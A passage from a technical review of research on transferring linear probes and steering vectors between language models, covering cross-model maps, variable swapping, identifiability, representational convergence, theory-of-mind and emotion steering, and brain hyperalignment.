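| Source and target | Truthfulness: R² | Probe kept | Steering kept | Sentiment: R² | Probe kept | Steering kept |
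|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.16 | 81% | 64% | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.26 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.14 | 83% | 54% | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.15 | 91% | 62% | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.13 | 89% | 69% | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

Steering vectors kept less of their function than probes did in 11 of the 12 transfers. Part of the difference arises because AUC cannot exceed 1, so a very good probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUC. Measured by separation, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering vectors in nine transfers. Sadeghi and Becker call the result a tendency, which seems right, since nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by the thresholds they fixed in advance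 and all 12 involve the same three models.

Nothing in the table suggests that a better fit helps preserve function. Probes transferred almost intact through maps that explained as little as 13% of the variance. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the best fit and the worst steering. The correlation between R-squared and the steering effect kept, calculated from the table, is −0.80 for truthfulness and 0.11 for sentiment. Six overlapping transfers aren't enough to establish that a better fit does harm.

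Cosine similarity was no better at predicting whether a vector would keep its function. The two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they kept 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can steer without matching it in those directions.

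### Swapping one variable between two networks

A better test changes a network's state and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search does this within one network, by replacing the part of an activation that holds a chosen variable. Grant extends it to pairs of networks in Model Alignment Search. For each network, the method learns a rotation with a scale factor, Q, that takes activations into common coordinates, a few of which are meant to hold the variable. Because Q is invertible, the result can return to the network's own coordinates. For a target activation h_T and a source activation h_S of the same width, the swap is

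h_new = Q_T⁻¹[(I − D)Q_T h_T + D Q_S h_S],

where D keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

Grant's main example is counting. A network reads a start symbol, between 1 and 20 objects of three kinds, and a trigger symbol. It must then write one response symbol per object, followed by an end symbol. Suppose the target stores the count in its first coordinate and something irrelevant in its second, and the source does the opposite. After two objects the target's activation is (2, 7). After five objects the source's is (4, 5). The search works as follows:

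1. Q_T leaves the target's activation as it is, and Q_S swaps the source's coordinates to give (5, 4).
2. D selects the first coordinate, so the new activation takes 5 from the source and keeps 7 from the target.
3. The target continues from (5, 7). If the first coordinate really holds the count, it should now write five responses and stop, although it saw only two objects.

Swapping the second coordinate instead would give (2, 4), and the target would still output two responses. In a real network, the count is spread over many neurons, so training has to find the rotations by adjusting them until swaps produce the predicted outputs, both between the networks in each direction and within each network. This helps keep irrelevant activity out of the shared coordinates. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the direction with the lower accuracy, and a trial counts as correct only if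 every predictable symbol is right.

Grant applied the method to GRUs, recurrent networks that carry a single activation forward from symbol to symbol. GRUs trained from different random starts could exchange states successfully using as few as four of the 128 dimensions. A GRU and a small transformer could not exchange states, even though their hidden states scored fairly high on both CKA and RSA, which compares the distances between inputs in each network. The transformer recounts the objects at every step from the earlier symbols, so changing an activation at one step doesn't alter later steps. Conversely, RSA gave a low score to the input embeddings of two GRUs that could exchange them.

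Similarity scores can't detect such differences because they count any shared pattern, including patterns that neither network uses. In the swap test, swapping a pattern that the target doesn't use leaves its output unchanged, so the test fails. The test is also stricter than stitching, which replaces the whole activation and so needs only one workable activation for each answer. A swapped variable has to work alongside the rest of the target's own activation, and in both directions. Stitching between the GRUs succeeded almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, which has too few dimensions for the swaps to work well.

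The method can also compare one variable across different tasks. Grant trained GRUs to count, to count modulo 4 and to round the count to a multiple of three. Each network had an identifiable number variable, but swapping it between tasks worked less well than swapping it within a network, so the networks don't all represent numbers in the same way. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, swapping states was more accurate between versions fine-tuned to be toxic than between toxic and non-toxic versions. Most of the evidence comes from tiny networks with known variables, and Grant acknowledges that the swapped coordinates may contain irrelevant information.

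### When must two networks agree?

Under certain conditions, two networks must have representations that a linear map connects. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models whose final activation f(x) gives each output y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where g(y) is the output's unembedding vector and the sum runs over all outputs y′. Language models that predict the next token have this form. Choose a reference token y₀ and let d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The log of the ratio of two probabilities no longer contains the sum:

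log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · d(y).

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and d′ in a space with the same number of dimensions, M, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then f(x) · d(y) = f′(x) · d′(y) for every token. Take M tokens whose vectors d(y) are linearly independent, make them the columns of a matrix L, and put their counterparts from the second model in L′. This gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

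f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The same matrix connects the two activations for every input. Statisticians call this identifiability, meaning that the outputs determine the representation, here up to an invertible linear map. Finding M independent tokens is easy because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The unembedding vectors change by the inverse transpose of the matrix, and probes are moved by the same rule.

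Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that a linear map connects the models' activations. For example, suppose two image classifiers place four classes at four points of a circle. The first puts cats at (1, 0), dogs at (0, 1), lorries at (−1, 0) and ships at (0, −1). The second swaps the dogs and the lorries. In both, each class's unembedding is ρ times its point, so the correct class scores ρ, its two neighbours score 0 and the opposite class scores −ρ. Both classifiers give the correct class a probability of 98.7% when ρ = 5 and 99.99% when ρ = 10. As ρ grows, the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero, but their activations do not change. No linear map connects those activations, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite, and cats and lorries are opposite each other in the first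 network but at right angles in the second.

The classifiers differ only in the very small probabilities they assign. Given a picture of a cat, the first rates "lorry" as less likely than "dog", while the second rates it as more likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ, gives such small probabilities little weight. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance using the logarithms of the probabilities and prove that models close by that measure do have similar representations.

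In the experiments, some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The extreme case may be less typical in language models, because they usually spread their probability over several plausible tokens. The theorem also applies only to the final activation, while most transfers use earlier layers. It is a reason to try linear maps, but it doesn't guarantee that one will work at layer 14.

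### Do networks converge?

Training might still push networks towards similar representations even where no theorem requires it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike across architectures, and even between vision and language, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Follow-up work in 2025 linked the trend to model size, length of training and type of data, and compared networks with biological vision.

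The most detailed criticism concerns the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. The first comes from width, because the chance level of CKA for two unrelated sets of activations with d dimensions and n texts grows roughly with d/n. Doubling the width of both models therefore about doubles the chance level. The second comes from depth. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the best chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

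They correct the score by shuffling the order of one model's texts, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's, and recomputing the score many times. If the original score was the highest across all layer pairs, they also take the highest across all pairs for each shuffle. They count only the part of the original score above the typical shuffled score as similarity.

After this correction, the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. To measure neighbour agreement, they list each input's k nearest other inputs in each network and count how many appear in both lists. With n inputs, the expected overlap by chance is k/(n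 − 1) of each list, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, whatever the networks' width.

This version is too weak to justify linear maps. Suppose six texts lie on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 in one network, and at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11 respectively in another. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both, yet the best straight-line fit explains only a quarter of the variance. Nielsen and colleagues' proof also relies on rearranging clusters while leaving their contents unchanged.

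Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange measures of agreement in a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis posits the convergence at the top, but its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that, without a criterion for what an activation represents, supporters of the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation of the world.

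The dispute has limited bearing on transfer. A map that predicts activations on new texts is direct evidence that two particular models share linear structure, whether or not all networks are converging. Sadeghi and Becker's maps provide such evidence for three model families. The hypothesis would matter more for predicting, before fitting a map, which pairs of models would work.

### Conditions for a successful transfer

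Fitting the map on texts from the same domain clearly improves the geometric match, but the evidence that it improves function is mixed. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well through maps fitted on neutral text. A small independent test moved probes from Llama-3.2-1B to the 3B version and from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using maps fitted either on 10,000 general texts or on the task's own texts. Between the Llama models, using the task's own texts instead of general texts raised accuracy on sentiment from 67% to 81%. Between Gemma and Qwen, it lowered accuracy at recognising sports news from 71% to 50%, which is chance. The case for matching the domain is strongest for methods that replace whole activations, because any error in the mean activation then passes directly into the target model.

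Strong evidence shows that the choice of layer matters, but there is no rule for choosing one. In Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, the effect of steering LLaMA towards truthful answers peaked about a third of the way through and had almost vanished by layer 28 of 32, where steering for sentiment was strongest. Armstrong and colleagues had more success with late teacher layers in the pairing they examined most closely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* reports that late-layer steering appeared to correct models that missed contradictions, but did so by raising the scores of certain answer words. Accuracy on entailment, which the models had already mastered, fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. A vector transferred into a late layer of the target could pass a narrow test in the same way.

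The strength of the intervention has the clearest effect. On GSM8K, the weakest setting Armstrong and colleagues tested, α = 0.25, was best in 99.4% of configurations, and the average correction rate was zero from α = 0.8 upwards. They seem to have inserted the same translated vector at every token the student wrote, which would explain why strong settings destroyed multi-step answers. Setting the strength relative to the activation's length doesn't make models comparable. In Gemma, a strength of 0.1 had about 100 times the side effect Sadeghi and Becker wanted, so they used 0.01. It is better to compare models at strengths that have the same side effect on neutral text.

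Related training seems to help, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the small independent test, a probe for sports news reached 97% accuracy when transferred between the two Llama models, close to the 98.6% of the target model's own probe, but only 71% between Gemma and Qwen. The test included only one related pair and one unrelated pair, so the gap could reflect those particular models. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred much better between model families, in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

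Steering can also fail to transfer between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a probe direction for cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. The model chose the tempting wrong answer between 31% and 69% of the time, depending on the steering strength. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, the same protocol moved this rate by at most five percentage points, in no consistent direction. A probe could still detect the distinction in its activations. The cause may be the reasoning training or just the steering scale, since some follow-up interventions hardly changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to a fixed vector at a fixed scale.

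Even a transfer that meets all these conditions needs a causal check, because some answers change under almost any perturbation. In an experiment with factual questions from PopQA, Sadeghi and Becker steered each model towards "I don't know" and compared the effect with that of a random direction with an equal side effect. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently when asked repeatedly, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for the random direction. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers in cases where the model had sometimes found the right answer by itself. Without a control, these corrections could pass for recovered knowledge, but the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

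## Can a model's representation of other people's beliefs and emotions be transferred?

Most of the patterns that researchers have moved between models affect how a model answers, such as whether it refuses or reasons in steps. Social reasoning also requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel, and to use this to predict their behaviour.

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In one story from BigToM, a set of questions built from templates, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor doesn't see the swap. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and the right answer is "oat milk", although the pitcher contains almond milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap, so the right answer is "almond milk".

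### Reading a character's beliefs

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of characters' beliefs inside 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. They gave each model a BigToM story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained linear probes on the activation at the final token. Some probes predicted whether the statement was actually true, and others predicted whether a character in the story, here Noor, believed it.

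Noor's view is harder to read because the right label depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement mentions. A statement about almond milk is true for her only if she saw the swap, and a statement about oat milk is true for her only if she didn't. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right label in all four cases, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them.

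Probes for reality reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, compared with 50% for guessing. They worked best from the middle layers onwards. Further training for chat raised accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in the 70B model.

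When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes had not simply memorised the examples. They could still have learned a rule that works only for BigToM, whose stories state outright whether the character saw the change. The belief probes also became less accurate when the researchers added ten random tokens or an irrelevant second statement to the prompt, and even when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. Probes for reality stayed at about 95% or above. If a belief probe did badly after transfer, it would be hard to tell whether the map or a change of wording was responsible.

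### Steering towards the right belief

Bortoletto and colleagues also used Contrastive Activation Addition to compute steering vectors from stories followed by right and wrong statements of the character's belief. They tested the vectors on three BigToM tasks: inferring a character's belief from what the character saw (forward belief), predicting the character's action from what the character saw (forward action), and inferring the character's belief from an action (backward belief). The table shows the percentage of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly, before and after steering.

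| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57 | 37 → 53 | 55 → 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

The scores for pairs are more informative than those for single versions, because the single-version scores seem to come from different steering settings. With steering, Llama-2-13B scored 85% on true-belief questions and 88% on false-belief questions in the forward-belief task, and it reportedly got both versions right in 66% of pairs. If the two single-version scores came from the same setting, the pair score would be at least 73%, since at most 15% of pairs could fail on the true-belief version and 12% on the false-belief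 version.

The chance level for pairs is also unclear. Random guessing between two answers would get a quarter of pairs right, but Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true-belief questions, false-belief questions and pairs in all three tasks. This pattern suggests a fixed bias, perhaps towards the first answer listed, with the right answers to both versions of a question in the same position. Steering may only have reversed this bias, which would explain the uniform 54%.

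An experiment on Gemma-3-4B has the same problem. Steering raised its accuracy on BigToM's forward-belief items from 32.5% to 46.7%. If each item is a single question with two possible answers, the steered model still did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If an item counts only when both versions are right, the score is above the 25% expected from guessing, but a model with a fixed preference could also reach it. In either case, the result doesn't show that steering gave the model an ability to track beliefs.

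A fixed preference can't explain the rise from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat. The vector helped that model answer these questions, and it also worked on backward-belief questions, which weren't used to compute it. But steering also improved accuracy on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, so part of the gain may come from the model answering this kind of question more reliably, whether or not anyone in the story is mistaken.

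### How a model connects a belief to a person

A probe can detect a belief without showing how the model arrived at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct works out what characters in a story believe, and they report the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report that the model was 95.7% accurate on such stories and 99% accurate on stories that state who can see whom.

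The model answers in four steps:

1. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activation that marks whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and the object to the token for the drink. The activation at "coffee" now connects the second character, the second object and the second drink.
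3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their IDs reach the final token. Attention finds the drink token with matching IDs and retrieves that drink's own ID, which is "second".
4. Attention uses this ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because a later token uses one copy of an ID to find an earlier token that holds another copy.

The researchers confirmed the last step by copying an activation from one story into another. In the other story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The model reads both stories with the same question about Carla's cup, and the researchers replace the final token's activation in the beer-and-coffee story with the one from the tea-and-water story. When they do this after layer 56, the model answers "tea", because the copied activation already contains that word. Between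 layers 34 and 52, it answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the copied activation contains only the ID for "first drink", which is beer in the beer-and-coffee story.

If the story states that Bob can see Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about those actions when answering questions about Bob. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

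The evidence for the mechanism is strong, though each experiment used 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. The evidence about false beliefs is weaker. Nobody in these stories swaps a drink, so a character who doesn't see the other's actions is ignorant rather than mistaken. Remembering who filled the cup is enough to answer a question about Carla's own cup. The researchers report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs.

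The model finds a belief by reference, which matters for transfer. The activation that determines the answer at layer 40 means "the first drink in this story", so its effect depends on the story the receiving model has read.

### Training activations to include mental states

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, go beyond steering with a fixed vector and train a model's early layers. They use two copies of one model. The first copy reads a dialogue x. The second receives the first copy's activations from one layer, h(x), and answers a question q about what the speakers believe, want or intend. Training minimises

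−log P(y | h(x), q),

where y is the correct answer and P is the probability that the second copy gives it. The second copy's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small adapters in the first copy, up to the chosen layer.

One set of dialogues consists of negotiations over food, water and firewood. The second copy of Llama-3-8B correctly identified one speaker's desires from layer 24 in 2% of cases before training and 51% afterwards. Li and colleagues then had it write the next line in each of 100 negotiations from the trained activations. The table gives human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. MindDial infers the other speaker's mental states in words before it replies.

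| Llama-3-8B | Use of mental states | Coherence | Negotiation strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| MindDial, by prompting | 0.275 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.360 | 0.545 | 0.515 |
| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |

Before training, the second copy answered best from early layers, and Li and colleagues conclude that models represent mental states mainly there. A simpler explanation is that early activations are still close to the words, so the second copy may be reading the dialogue and working out the mental states on its own. Its accuracy from layer 0, the start of the network, was already close to the unmodified model's. Bortoletto and colleagues found that characters' beliefs become readable only in the middle layers, and the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B also happen well after the first few layers.

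The two halves of CoSToM are copies of one model, so they share coordinates and need no map between them. Training requires labelled mental states. CoSToM shows that training can make these states easier for another copy of the model to use, but not that an unrelated model could use them.

### Moving six emotions between models

None of these experiments moves a belief vector from one model to another. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) did move vectors for six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, which take both text and images and each have about 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations.

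To compute a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged a model's activations over stories or pictures expressing it and subtracted the average over all six emotions. They then removed the directions along which neutral examples varied most and scaled the result to length one. This gave each model separate sets of vectors from text and from images.

The map between two models was the rotation or reflection that best matched their activations on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Fitting it used neither the emotion vectors nor their labels, which avoids circularity. Maps fitted on 3,000 neutral faces worked better for image vectors, but those faces came from a dataset of facial expressions.

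To test a vector, they added it at every image token while the target processed a photograph of a face, then asked the target how the person felt. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word, using the ImageNet maps. An increase of 3 multiplies the probability by about 20. The last column gives the cosine between the mapped text vectors and the target's own text vectors.

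| Source and target | Target's own image vectors | Image vectors, unmapped | Image vectors, mapped | Text vectors, unmapped | Text vectors, mapped | Cosine, mapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 0.04 | 3.33 | 0.16 | 3.01 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-3 to InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
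| InternVL3.5 to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.45 | 3.21 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL to InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.35 |

In the four transfers that involve Ministral-3, unmapped vectors did almost nothing, while mapped image vectors had 52% to 67% of the effect of the target's own vectors. The effect was also selective, since mapped text vectors lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions by 0.11 to 0.47 on average. Subtracting the vectors reversed the effects on both the intended emotion and the other five. Random rotations had almost no effect.

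The most surprising result is that the transferred text vectors steered well even though their cosines with the target's own text vectors were only 0.18 to 0.29 across both kinds of map in these four transfers. Those values are far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but low because the maps learned only from images. After centring, 3,000 photographs span at most 2,999 dimensions, so they can't determine how the map handles the remaining dimensions, and text vectors may extend into those.

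As with the sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma, a low cosine between the mapped vector and the target's own vector doesn't weaken steering if the part that differs has no effect. Suppose the target's vector is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the mapped vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87). Their cosine is about 0.25, but they steer equally well if only the first coordinate influences the emotion word.

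The transfers between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 support this explanation. The two models' text vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 without any map. The image-based map reduced it to 0.35, but the vectors kept about 70% of their steering effect. Xing and colleagues also split Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part that lies in a subspace of at most five dimensions shared by all three models, and a remainder. The shared part steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the remainder hardly steered at all.

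Mapping did not help transfer between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 in either direction. The two models already had similar coordinates, probably because InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3. The map fitted on neutral faces raised the cosine similarity between their image vectors from 0.71 to 0.83 but slightly weakened steering, another case in which a closer geometric match did not improve functional transfer.

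Xing and colleagues also averaged the aligned vectors over the three models and mapped the averages to Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The averaged vectors steered both models, although the averages included no vectors from either. This makes it less likely that the transfer depends on a peculiarity of one pair of models.

However, a change in log-probability doesn't always change the answer. Steering Qwen3-VL towards disgust with its own vector made "disgusted" the top answer for fewer than 1% of 3,500 images, while steering towards the other emotions succeeded on 14% to 60%. The transfer experiments used only photographs that the target model had already classified correctly, so they show that steering can control a model's judgement of emotions but don't show that it can improve that judgement.

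### Whose emotion, and whose belief?

Xing and colleagues also tested whether steering an emotion changed only the model's answers about the person in the photograph. They steered Qwen3-VL with its own vectors and asked about the person shown, the assistant itself and someone who wasn't in the picture. On one dataset of faces, the log-probability of the steered emotion rose by 2.37 for the person shown, 1.61 for the assistant and 1.63 for the absent person. Steering should have affected only the first of these, but the other two increases were about two thirds as large. The effect on answers about the assistant is relevant to proposals that a system could understand others through its representation of itself.

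Such spillover does little harm when there is only one face to judge, but it would ruin an answer about beliefs. Suppose a second barista, Omar, sees the swap that Noor misses. Let w · h measure how strongly the model's later layers favour "oat milk" over "almond milk" for an activation h. Adding a steering vector v gives

w · (h + v) = w · h + w · v,

so the answer moves by the same amount whether the question is about Noor or Omar. The vector can't favour oat milk for Noor and almond milk for Omar.

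Real models are not linear, so a fixed vector could still help by strengthening a process that distinguishes the two characters, such as a lookback. This may be how steering raised scores on pairs in the larger Llama-2 models. But the vector would only elicit this process, so the target model would need to have it already. The usual test for an emotion vector is easier to pass, because a vector can pass it by pushing every answer towards "angry".

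Questions about Noor, Omar and the pitcher can separate real belief tracking from simpler tendencies.

| What the model does | Noor's belief | Omar's belief | Actual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks each person's belief | Oat | Almond | Almond |
| Favours the original contents | Oat | Oat | Oat |
| Favours the current contents | Almond | Almond | Almond |
| Assumes nobody saw the swap | Oat | Oat | Almond |

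An ordinary false-belief task includes only the question about Noor, so models with three of these four tendencies would pass it. Two would still pass if the task added a question about the actual contents. Only the question about Omar, the true-belief control, would detect a model that assumes everyone is mistaken.

### A direct test of belief transfer

A direct test would first fit a map between the two models' representations, using ordinary text with no stories about beliefs. Researchers would then compute a belief-attribution vector in the source model, map it and add it to the target model's activations. The target model should sometimes fail the belief-attribution task, since a model that always succeeds can't improve.

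The stories need more variety than BigToM offers. Some should involve hidden objects, misleading packaging or lies instead of swaps. In others, someone could tell Noor about a change she didn't see, so that the words "does not see" no longer indicate the answer. The vector should be extracted from some kinds of story and tested on others, and the right answer should appear first as often as second. A story should count as solved only if the model answers correctly about every character and about reality.

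The mapped vector then needs the usual comparisons with the target's own vector and with random directions that have the same side effect on neutral text. Vectors computed from shuffled labels would be another control. Prompting the target to first list what each character has seen, and then answer, would show whether the vector is needed. Arithmetic and factual questions would show whether the vector damages the target's other abilities.

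If the vector passed, it would show that one model's tendency to consider other people's beliefs can work in another, but not that the belief itself had moved. To test that, researchers could adapt Prakash and colleagues' experiment to two models. They would give the source model the story about tea and water, and the target model the one about beer and coffee. They would then map only the ordering ID for "first drink" from the source's final token to the target's. If the two models refer to beliefs in the same way, the target should answer "beer", a word that is not in the source's story. If Carla came second in the source story instead, the mapped ID should leave the target's answer, "coffee", unchanged.

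## Could a system understand others by reusing its representation of itself?

Moving a belief or emotion vector between models requires a source model that already represents other people. Some researchers hope a system could instead understand others by reusing the patterns it has learned for its own goals, knowledge and rewards. It would then understand Noor's mistake about the milk through whatever represents its own beliefs. Any map would connect two uses of one activation space instead of two networks.

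The proposal combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that reusing its self-model helps a system work out what others believe and will do. The second is that a system that represents someone's suffering as it represents its own will want to reduce it. The third is that such a system will be less likely to deceive or harm people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system could predict people well without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does, or care deeply about them and still lie to them, as a devoted parent may.

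### Maps between brains

Neuroscientists face the same coordinate problem as researchers who compare networks. A functional MRI scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, and the values at one moment form a vector much like a network's activation. Aligning two brains by their anatomy doesn't align these vectors, because the fine-grained pattern for the same content differs from person to person.

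Hyperalignment, which Haxby and colleagues (2020) review in *Hyperalignment*, rotates each person's patterns into a common space. Everyone watches the same film in the scanner. If the rows of Bᵢ are person i's patterns at successive moments, the method looks for the matrices Rᵢ that minimise

Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖²,

where M is the average of the transformed patterns and the sum runs over people. In the standard version each Rᵢ is a Procrustes map, a rotation or reflection, and the procedure aligns each new person to the average of those already aligned.

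Hyperalignment was much more accurate than anatomical alignment when researchers used other people's data to identify a short stretch of film from a person's brain activity. It scored 13.7%, compared with 1.0% for anatomical alignment, in a kind of test where guessing can score below 0.1%. Classifiers trained on other people's aligned data also recognised still pictures of faces, animals and objects at least as well as classifiers trained on the person's own data, even though the maps were fitted on responses to a film. Maps fitted on a narrow set of stimuli did not generalise well to other experiments. Maps between language models have the same problem when the fitting texts are too uniform.

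After alignment, the differences between people were smaller but more consistent from one recording to another, so they probably reflect how individuals process the film and not just measurement error.

None of this bears directly on the self-model proposal, because hyperalignment compares two people in the same situation. It could match Anna's pattern for a burnt hand with Ben's, but the proposal concerns what happens in Ben's brain when he watches Anna burn her hand. The patterns that hyperalignment finds can also carry information that the brain never uses.

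Hyperalignment needs people to see the same things. Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*, dropped that requirement. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a separate encoder for each person that places every brain response on a 32-dimensional sphere. Noisy copies of one response should land close together, and different responses far apart.
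2. Match the two people's responses by looking for the pairing under which the similarities within one set best resemble those within the other. Then fit a rotation or reflection to the matched pairs.
3. Adjust one of the encoders to bring the two sets closer together.

The second step works because distances can identify points without labels. Suppose three responses lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one person, and at 10, 11 and 13 in another, but we don't know which corresponds to which. Only pairing 0 with 10, 1 with 11 and 3 with 13 preserves all the distances. If the responses were at 0, 1 and 2 in the first person and 10, 11 and 12 in the second, the reversed order would fit equally well. The method therefore requires the distances between responses to be similar in both people and irregular enough that only one pairing fits well.

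Nakamura and colleagues tested whether similarity structure can stand in for shared labels when mapping between representations, first in artificial networks and then in human brain scans. In some cases the map was similar to one fitted with labels, and they could reconstruct images from a person's brain activity without training a decoder for that person. The experiments support the idea for vision but did not test beliefs or feelings.

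### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

A 2025 study in *Nature*, led by Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined social behaviour more directly. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the team recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of interacting mice. They divided each animal's neural activity into a shared subspace, where it varied with the partner's activity, and a unique subspace, where it did not. Inhibitory neurons had a larger shared subspace than excitatory ones.

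The researchers then trained artificial agents to interact and applied the same analysis. Shared activity appeared in the agents too, and disrupting it substantially reduced their social behaviour. Most of the brain research lacks this kind of causal test. But the researchers disrupted the activity in the agents, so the result doesn't establish that shared activity drives social behaviour in mice.

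Shared activity also differs from a reused self-model. Two agents' activity may vary together because both are tracking the same event, or because each represents what the other is doing. The team reports that the shared activity reflected representations of the partner's actions, not only coordinated behaviour. An agent needs such representations to chase, block or fight a partner as much as to help one. It would also be useful to know whether disrupting an equal amount of unique activity does less damage.

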